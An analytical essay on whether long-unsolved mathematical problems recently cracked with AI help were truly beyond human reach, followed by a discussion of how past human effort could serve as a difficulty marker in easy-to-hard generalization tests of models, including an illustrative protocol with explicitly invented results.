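Huang put a plus or minus sign on every edge of the cube so that each square has an odd number of minus signs. Let A be the matrix that records these signs, with a row and a column for each corner. Two corners two steps apart are joined by exactly two two-step routes, whose contributions to A² cancel, so A² is n times the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of A are therefore √n and −√n, each with 2<sup>n−1</sup> independent eigenvectors. The vectors that are zero outside the chosen set form a space of dimension greater than 2<sup>n−1</sup>, so that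 space contains an eigenvector v for √n. At the corner where v has its largest entry in absolute value, √n times that entry equals a signed sum of the entries at its neighbors. None of those entries is larger in absolute value, so at least √n of the neighbors must be in the set.

Huang had worked on the problem on and off for about seven years. His proof fits none of the five explanations neatly. Eigenvalues are a nineteenth-century idea and computer scientists use them all the time, so they were hardly hidden in another field. His choice of signs was new, but it was a small device, not a new theory. If we count every such device as a missing idea, that explanation covers nearly every open problem and can't be used to predict anything.

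A missing tool better explains the failures on the Conway knot, at least for part of its history. John Conway listed this knot, which has 11 crossings, in 1970. Mathematicians wanted to know whether it is slice, meaning it bounds a smooth disk in four-dimensional space. By 2018 they had answered this for every other knot with at most 12 crossings. The usual tests failed on the Conway knot, partly because many of them cannot distinguish it from a closely related knot that is slice.

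Lisa Piccirillo, then a graduate student, heard about the problem in 2018 and solved it in less than a week. Every knot has a trace, a four-dimensional shape built from it, and two knots with the same trace are either both slice or both not slice. Piccirillo constructed a second knot with the same trace as the Conway knot. She then showed that the second knot is not slice, using a test that Jacob Rasmussen had introduced in 2004. The test gives no answer for the Conway knot.

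For the first 34 years, people lacked one of the tools Piccirillo used. For the next 14, they had it but applied it only to the original knot or did not find a suitable partner. Piccirillo already studied traces, so her week of work drew on years of preparation. Her success shows that the time needed to solve a problem depends greatly on who works on it.

### Trying to prove a false statement

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among N points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, a point far from the edge has four others at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking a large grid by a factor of five therefore roughly triples the number of unit distances. For larger grids, Erdős used distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways, and reached N<sup>1+c/log log N</sup> pairs for some constant c > 0. He conjectured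 that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is at most a constant times N<sup>1+ε</sup>.

Mathematicians had worked seriously on the problem for a long time. Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Nobody had improved the upper limit on the number of pairs since 1984. But most mathematicians who looked at the conjecture assumed it was true and tried to prove it, Devlin recounts in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*.

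The OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture in May 2026 looked for a better arrangement of points. It built a grid in a higher-dimensional space, where symmetries make the same distance occur more often, and found a way to flatten the grid onto the plane. For N points, the result has more than a fixed multiple of N<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs at the same distance, with ε about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon raised ε above 0.014. Even N<sup>0.014</sup> reaches 2 only when N is about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so experiments with small sets of points would have given little sign that the conjecture was false.

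Suppose people spent 100 researcher-years on a false conjecture, but only 10 of those looking for a counterexample. If such a search succeeds at a rate of 0.02 per researcher-year, 10 years would give it an 18% chance of success, and 100 years would give it an 86% chance. Anyone who treated all 100 years as evidence about the search would greatly overestimate how hard the counterexample was to find.

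The model's solution required both doubting Erdős and using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. The need for those tools fits the explanation that the idea existed elsewhere. Once people had seen the method, they could use it themselves. The Decoder reports that within a week researchers had adapted it to disprove another major conjecture.

The Jacobian conjecture was even older. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939 for maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map stretches small regions. The example's determinant is 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), is also a polynomial map. Keller conjectured that a polynomial map over the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a nonzero constant.

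Mathematicians had proved the Jacobian conjecture for all maps of degree 2 and, in two variables, for degrees up to 100. Several had published general proofs that turned out to be wrong. Some people looked for counterexamples, and in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found one to a related conjecture about real numbers, in which the Jacobian determinant must never be zero but need not be constant. In July 2026, 87 years after Keller posed the question, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the original conjecture in higher dimensions.

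By a known theorem, any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. A person can verify one by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points, and a computer algebra program can do both. People can easily follow a counterexample of this kind, although Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was reaching places where the human mind can't follow. The hard part was finding one among all possible polynomial maps.

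Erdős problems #1 and #74 were also false conjectures. But counterexamples settled only a minority of the old problems solved in 2026, so most of the long failures to solve them need another explanation.

### A shared first move

Problem #1196 is the clearest case of people starting in the same wrong direction. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes. The conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1966, is that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Specialists had not neglected the problem, and in 2023 Jared Lichtman lowered the upper bound to about 1.4.

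On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the conjecture to GPT-5.4 Pro with a short prompt. *21st Century Mathematics* (2026) reports that the model returned a proof after an hour and a half. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that, according to commenters, earlier attempts had begun by translating the problem into probability theory, while GPT worked with it as stated. Physics World instead attributes the probabilistic version to Erdős. Castelvecchi's account is more plausible, because the conjecture is about a sum over whole numbers and involves no randomness.

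The key tool was the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have long used to count primes. It gives every power of a prime p the weight log p and every other number the weight 0. The weights of the divisors of n add up to log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2 + log 2 + log 3, which equals log 12. Dividing the weights by log n therefore turns them into probabilities.

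The argument starts from a suitably random, very large number and repeatedly divides it by prime powers chosen with these probabilities, producing a path of numbers. The chance that the path passes through a given number a is close to 1/(a log a). Every number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. The chances for all members of the set therefore add up to at most 1, and the approximation error vanishes as x grows. Tao told Castelvecchi that GPT's solution had implicitly established a link between numbers and probability, so probability was useful, though not in the form that people had tried first.

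The aftermath also fits this explanation. Within two days, others had checked the proof in Lean and Tao had found a different, simpler one. heise online's *Creative solution* reports Lichtman's view that the model's raw output was quite poor and needed an expert to interpret it, and suggests that a kind of mental block had made the problem seem harder than it was. As in the shared-toolkit model, sixty years of failure were mainly evidence that one approach did not work.

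### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to x always stays within roughly √x of a smooth estimate. The hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct.

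Many mathematicians had expected the problem to last much longer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently guessed that a proof with AI's help would come in 2050. Expert forecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. In March Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and he may still turn out to be right about that, even though his date was 24 years too late.

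*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. If the zeta function had a zero that violated the hypothesis, the sum would exceed this bound somewhere, so no such zero exists.

Alpöge and Claude obtained the bound by adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis over finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a function that is zero to a high order at every solution, meaning that many of its derivatives are zero there too. The function's limited degree restricts how many zeros it can have, counting each as many times as its order, so there can't be many solutions. The method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, which have no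 derivatives. The new proof achieves a similar effect with a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes remarks in Quanta Magazine by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. For more than a century after the hypothesis was posed, then, nobody could have found this proof, and failures from that time are no evidence of how hard it was to put together once that number theory existed.

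Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that on a first look the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a network of results and conjectures linking number theory with the study of symmetry. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compared the Lean code of five major proofs and found that this one drew on the most fields, equivalent to using 12 fields equally. When one step relied on another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share of the five. Zador is not a mathematician, and his program assigned steps to fields largely by file and theorem names, so the figures indicate breadth only roughly.

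It is harder to judge whether labor was the main obstacle. The original proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's attempts to write it in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. But *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days later, so more than 99% of the original length was unnecessary. Finding a proof can still take much more work than its final length suggests, and Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that AI models could write proofs of only three or four pages, so the amount of work a person with AI could take on had grown greatly within half a year.

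The evidence so far fits a combination of explanations. Some ingredients did not exist for most of the hypothesis's history, and once they did, they were spread across so many specialties that few people could have known them all.

### When failure was the evidence

When repeated attempts to find a much faster algorithm fail, computer scientists sometimes adopt the working assumption that none exists. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and a simple method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and methods from 1962 take about n³ steps. After decades of failing to do substantially better, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm solves 3SUM in n<sup>2−ε</sup> steps, or all-pairs shortest paths in n<sup>3−ε</sup> steps, for any fixed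 ε > 0.

These claims are much stronger than calling a problem hard for people, because they rule out any fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers relied on them to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm either, by showing that a fast algorithm for any of those problems would speed up 3SUM or shortest paths.

The evidence was stronger than a count of failures. People had found small improvements to both methods, but the savings always grew more slowly than any fixed power of n, which looked like a barrier. In 2010 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams also showed that a substantially faster algorithm for shortest paths, or for any of several other network problems, would give one for all of them. Failures by people with quite different goals therefore supported the same hypothesis.

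Both hypotheses were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The hypotheses ruled out any saving of this kind, however small, but these savings have no practical value. For a billion numbers, n<sup>0.0008</sup> is about 1.02, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even under ideal conditions.

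3SUM is the strongest case against drawing absolute conclusions from failure. Experts had spent decades looking both for a faster algorithm and for a proof that none exists, and they had strong reasons to announce any success. Their failures still did not rule out an algorithm that was only slightly faster than the old ones and needed an idea none of them had. Researchers could now adopt a weaker hypothesis, for example that 3SUM needs at least n<sup>1.9</sup> steps. The old failures are compatible with that too, but anyone who relies on them alone would be repeating an inference that has just failed.

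### The dispute over known techniques

Many AI solutions used methods that mathematicians already knew. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive solutions so far had applied known techniques. Castelvecchi judged in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. One can conclude that people could have solved these problems all along.

Reactions to the unit distance result give this reading some support. The Decoder quotes Bloom as saying his surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned the result was a disproof, and it lessened further when he saw the construction. Devlin says the model succeeded because it worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and put considerable effort into known approaches. He adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity, which suggests he thinks a student could have done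 it, but not that it would have been easy.

Other mathematicians think that finding the right combination was the difficult part. Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, told OpenAI that the proof showed current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. OpenAI's October papers used it to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative", even though he knew the technique better than almost anyone.

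A proof can be hard to find even when every technique it needs is already known. Suppose mathematics has 500 techniques and a problem needs a particular three of them, out of about 20.7 million possible sets of three. A specialist who knows 50 techniques can form 19,600 sets, or about 0.1% of the total. Ten specialists who between them know all 500 can still form only about 1% if each works alone. Real mathematicians collaborate and don't choose techniques at random, but each can still form only a small share of the combinations, so a model that has learned from nearly all the literature has a large advantage.

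*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) looked for such a difference in published texts by comparing AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. AI systems had reported a solution or substantial progress on all 11, which include the unit distance conjecture and #728. Trained classifiers scored each text. The AI accounts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on connecting different fields (95% interval 0.17 to 1.46) and 1.01 higher on settling the problem. The human papers scored 1.18 higher on explaining their methods and 1.09 higher on raising questions for later research.

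The result for links between fields is what one would expect if the difficulty was finding combinations. But Ding warns that the scores describe how texts present research, not how anyone thought. The comparison is also uneven, because Ding selected problems on which AI had succeeded, while many of the human papers had left them open. A stronger test would compare the AI accounts with papers in which people solved old problems. If those papers also connected more fields than earlier failed attempts had, the difference would be a feature of successful solutions rather than of AI.

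The two sides also mean different things by "a new idea". Some mathematicians count only new theory, meaning new concepts and definitions that others can build on. François Charton of the company AxiomMath told Physics World in May 2026 that theory building was "completely out of reach" for AI. In August a research version of Claude made progress on the distribution of primes, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Both statements can be true if an idea can be new without being a theory, as Huang's arrangement of signs was.

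Epoch AI notes that nobody can know in advance which open problems need new theory. Studying a solution shows only whether that particular proof relied on new theory, and a later proof may need less of it.

The evidence therefore better supports the view that the ingredients were hard to combine in the cases of the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, since people had access to them for years and had strong reasons to use them. The view that people had simply not reached the problem fits #1196 better, because its proof is short and people who knew the field simplified it in two days, so neither view can be right about all the cases.

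### Which claim survives

None of these cases supports the claim that a problem was "beyond human reach" in the absolute sense that no person could ever have solved it. Huang and Piccirillo solved old problems themselves. Tao's proof of #1196 and Sawin's improvement to the unit distance result show that people could work with the ideas as soon as they saw them. This makes it hard to argue that no person could have found the ideas unaided, though it doesn't prove that they would have.

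A claim on the budget reading can still hold, but to be precise it must specify who works on the problem, what methods they use and what they are trying to show, as well as the number of researcher-years. Specialists who kept translating #1196 into the same form of probability theory might well have failed for another sixty years, but they might have solved it in a week from a different starting point. No budget would have been enough to prove the unit distance conjecture, because it is false.

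Nobody knows how much work people without AI would have needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If Masullo or someone else can repair the draft without AI, the hypothesis was within reach of human methods in 2026.

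## Using the marker to test easy-to-hard generalization

To study easy-to-hard generalization, testers need problems that are harder for a model than the ones it learned from, and a way to tell whether it solved them. The problems don't have to be impossible for people. Past attempts to solve problems may help testers choose which ones to use, but checking a model's solutions is much harder when nobody knows the answers.

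### Experiments with known answers

In the usual design, one version of a model learns from easy questions, another learns from hard ones, and a third gets no extra training. All of them then answer the same hard questions. Hase and colleagues summarized the results as the share of the "supervision gap" that easy training recovers:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy on hard questions after that kind of training. If accuracy is 50% with no extra training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap.

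For the open model Llama-2-70b, easy training usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, whether Hase and colleagues defined hardness by school grade, expert rating or one of five other measures. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, so the finding does not depend on one definition of hardness. Easy training recovered less of the gap as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. Ten examples could be enough, which led Hase and colleagues to suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

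Sun and colleagues trained one model to write solutions and another, called a reward model, to score them, using human supervision only from levels 1 to 3 of a five-level competition dataset. When they used the reward model to help choose among many candidate solutions, accuracy improved most on the harder problems. They concluded that the ability to judge solutions carries over to hard problems better than the ability to write them. Using the scores to train the solver further helped much less. In one run, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5.

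Newer results are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set into ten bands by how hard the questions were for language models, then trained models on one band at a time. The gains were largest in neighboring bands and shrank with distance, and some models did worse on distant bands than they had before training. Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come from the measure. A ratio can be close to 100% even when both kinds of training help very little, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any band on one of the datasets that both studies used.

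Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning now often define a hard problem by the model's failures. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard if the model fails in all 64 attempts, and *POPE* (2026) uses a similar rule. Such problems matter because common training methods reward an answer for being better than the model's other answers to the same question, so if every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

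A model can fail every attempt at a problem and still be close to solving it. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), researchers tested a model on 98 problems it had never solved. They gave it a simpler problem that needed a skill from the hard problem's solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. But the researchers needed the solutions to identify the missing skill, and all these designs need known answers to score the attempts.

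### Checking a solution without an answer key

Open problems have no known answers for a model to train on, so the "hard" term in the formula can't be calculated. A tester can still measure how much training on easy problems improves on no training. The closest substitute for a model trained on the open problems is one trained on the hardest solved problems.

The tester also needs a way to check new solutions. Epoch AI uses a separate verifier program for each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems. If the task is to find a polynomial with certain symmetries, the program tests whether the submitted polynomial has them. If the task is to find a construction that works for every whole number, the solver submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every whole number, but it isn't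 a proof. FrontierMath Erdős instead requires a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

| | Verifier program | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver submits | An object or an algorithm | A proof or disproof of a fixed statement |
| Which problems it excludes | Those that ask for a general proof and have no object to check | Those that are hard to state with the definitions in Lean's library |
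| What acceptance shows | That the submission passed the tests, which may fall short of proof | That the formal statement is true or false |
| What happens if the desired object doesn't exist | The task is impossible | The solver can prove that it doesn't exist |
| What can hide a correct idea | A faulty program | The work of writing the proof in Lean |

*Two ways to check solutions to open problems.*

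Most open problems ask for a general proof, as Epoch AI points out, so tests that rely on verifier programs exclude most of mathematics. Lean covers much more, but its library lacks many standard results. A model may have to prove those results before it can finish a short argument, and this can take more work than the argument itself.

If the easy training in an easy-to-hard experiment consists of Lean proofs, the model may improve on the open problems only because it has become better at writing Lean. A tester can check for this by asking each version of the model to formalize known proofs written in ordinary language. If training improves this skill but not the success rate on problems where the model must find the argument itself, there is no evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

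Experts can also check proofs written in ordinary language. This excludes few problems, but it takes a lot of time and experts can make mistakes. OpenAI reported in *First Proof submissions* that it first thought one of its model's ten proofs was likely correct, then changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by others.

### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of its own problems are unsolvable applies to tasks with verifier programs. For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems whose contributors thought there was at least an 80% chance that a solution existed in the required form. But contributors who gave a probability between 50% and 80% were often very unsure.

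If a model solves 10% of such a set, its success rate on the solvable problems is between 11% and 17%. That uncertainty is tolerable when comparing two models on the same problems, but more serious when comparing groups of problems, because the share of impossible problems may differ between groups. Suppose a model solves 30% of the solvable problems in each of two groups, but 10% of one group and 40% of the other are impossible. It will score 27% on the first and 18% on the second, so the second will look harder even though its solvable problems are not.

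A single failure is therefore weak evidence, but failure on a whole group of problems is stronger. If each of ten problems had a 40% chance of being impossible, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were impossible would be about 1 in 10,000. In Lean, a model can also disprove a false conjecture, which removes most of the uncertainty about whether a problem can be solved. The exception is a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the continuum hypothesis.

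### Solved problems and earlier training

Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models may find it online or learn it in training. Epoch AI therefore retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems and doesn't report percentage scores for individual models. For FrontierMath Erdős, it suggests leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. Solutions to 17 conjectures were known by 29 October, so a model trained on later data could be tested on only the remaining 51.

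Filtering out solved problems makes comparisons over time unfair. Suppose a model solves 10 of 60 problems, and the tester removes them before testing its successor. The old model scores zero on the remaining 50 because it has already failed them, so the successor needs only one success to come out ahead. A successor with the same abilities could also score zero and appear to have gotten worse. It is safer to test all the versions at the same time, before anyone publishes a solution.

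A larger difficulty is that the strongest models have probably trained on research papers and advanced proofs, not just easy problems. When one of them solves an open problem, it has gone beyond what people had solved, but it has not necessarily generalized from easy problems to hard ones. To test that generalization, a tester must control the training, for example by taking two copies of a base model and giving only one of them extra training on easy problems. Even then, the extra training may mostly bring out what the base model had already learned from hard material.

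Few people outside the large laboratories can train a model strong enough for this experiment. An independent researcher would have to start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested a system built on one such model, Kimi K3, on ten research problems that people had already solved, and every answer had major errors. If both versions of a model solve nothing, the experiment can't show whether training on easy problems helped.

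### Problems solved but not published

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids many of these difficulties. Its contributors supply problems that arose in their own research and that they have solved, but whose solutions they have not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also asked contributors to record in advance how difficult each problem was, for example by how long it took them to solve, which nobody can report for an open problem.

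They asked for problems with proofs of at most eight pages and had the contributors try them on several AI models first. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models in these trials solved none of the ten remaining problems. In the main test, experts gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on seven of the ten. No system made substantial progress on the problem in metric geometry.

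The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems at a total cost of $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof describes this as an improvement of two problems each for ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model, but Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

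Ten problems also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A score of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. *First Proof* (2026), the paper on the first batch, said its ten questions were too few to count as a benchmark.

At least one person has solved each of these problems, so they can show whether a model handles research that is hard for people, but not whether it can go beyond what people can do. They also lose their value as a test once the answers are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system passed all ten problems of the second batch, one of them with a partial result. By then the solutions had been online for months, and a model had checked the system's other nine answers.

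### A hint from new conjectures

If past effort marks difficulty for AI, a model should do much better on conjectures that hardly anyone has tried. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, most of them only a few months old. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a proof or counterexample for 82 on its first attempt, at a typical cost of about a dollar each. When the same model checked these answers in a second run, it accepted 80% to 85% of them, or about a third of the sample. The same model solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, most of which mathematicians have studied heavily, with a budget of $300 each.

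These figures probably overstate the difference. No expert checked the answers to the new conjectures, while FrontierMath Erdős required Lean proofs. Some counterexamples also exploited loose wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. And the new conjectures differ from Bloom's selection in age, past effort and importance, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

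### A worked protocol for 60 problems

A planned experiment could separate a problem's age from the effort put into solving it. The protocol below is based on the evidence so far, but it is not an established standard, and its problems and results are invented. The tester starts with 60 problems listed as open and proceeds as follows.

1. Audit the status of each problem. Five turn out to have published solutions, three have wording that nobody can settle, and four would follow from other problems on the list. That leaves 48. Losing a fifth is realistic, since Jenne and colleagues removed 337 of 2,261 conjectures, or 15%, in a second check of status alone.
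2. Record effort and age separately. At least two specialists estimate the researcher-years that people have spent on each problem, leaving out work by AI. Their estimates will be rough, so the bands in the next step must be wide.
3. Sort the problems into bands and publish the list before any test. Sixteen have received less than 1 researcher-year of work, 16 between 1 and 10, and 16 more than 10. In each band, half the problems are more than 40 years old. Real problems would rarely divide so evenly, so a tester would need more candidates to choose from.
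4. Add 16 solved but unpublished problems as controls. If the model fails at all of these too, it is probably too weak for the experiment.
5. Prepare two versions of the same base model, and give one of them extra training on easy problems with reliable solutions.
6. Fix the budget. Each version gets one attempt at each problem, with the same tools and a limit of $300, and must submit a Lean proof or disproof. The 64 problems cost at most $19,200 per version. Single attempts at many problems are a better use of the money than repeated attempts at a few.
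7. Report every attempt, including its cost and, for failures, whether the model gave up, ran out of money or could not formalize its argument.

Suppose the two versions get these results on the open problems.

| Past effort in researcher-years | With easy training, older problems | With easy training, newer problems | With easy training, all | Without easy training, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
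| 1 to 10 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| More than 10 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

*Invented results for 48 open problems.*

The version trained on easy problems solved 13 of the 48 problems, and its success rate fell from 50% to 25% to 6% as past effort rose. If the 13 successes had been scattered at random, a decline at least this steep would occur about 0.4% of the time. The model solved seven of the older problems and six of the newer ones, so age made almost no difference. In this example, past effort is a useful marker of difficulty for the model, but age is not.

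To see whether easy training helped, the tester compares the two versions problem by problem. If the trained version solved every problem the other did, it solved eight more as well. If training made no difference, the chance that all eight would favor the trained version is 1 in 256. This is good evidence that easy training helped on open problems in general. But only one of the eight is in the band with the most past effort, so any claim that the benefit extends to much-attempted problems rests on a single success.

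### If success does not fall with effort

Suppose the trained version solves four problems in the lowest band, five in the middle and four in the highest. The tester could no longer say that the problems with the most past effort were the hardest for this model. Solving them would still be new mathematics, but not evidence of easy-to-hard generalization. The similar results across bands would not show that the model finds all the problems equally easy either, because several other explanations would fit.

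The set of problems may be too small to show a difference between the bands. If the true success rate were 20% in the lowest band and 5% in the highest, the observed rate in the lowest band would still be no higher than in the highest about 14% of the time. More problems would make this less likely.

The effort estimates may also be wrong, especially if many failed attempts went unpublished. A tester can check whether the specialists agreed, and whether the order reappears among only the problems they agreed on. But any new sorting chosen after seeing the results is only a hypothesis to test on the next set of problems, because some way of dividing 48 problems will nearly always produce a neat decline.

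If the estimates hold up and a larger set gives the same result, the most likely explanation is that different things are hard for people and for the model. The tester could then rank the problems by the failures of other AI models and see whether that ranking better predicts the tested model's success. The ranking would have to exclude the tested model's own failures, since they can't independently predict its success.

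Success could even rise with past effort if the model can build on earlier partial results. Running the test with and without a searchable collection of papers might show whether this happens. Epoch AI reports that such a collection made no difference to accuracy on the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, but these have been studied so little that there may have been few relevant papers to find. The comparison would be more informative on problems that many people have attempted, though a model without the collection could still use papers it had learned from in training.
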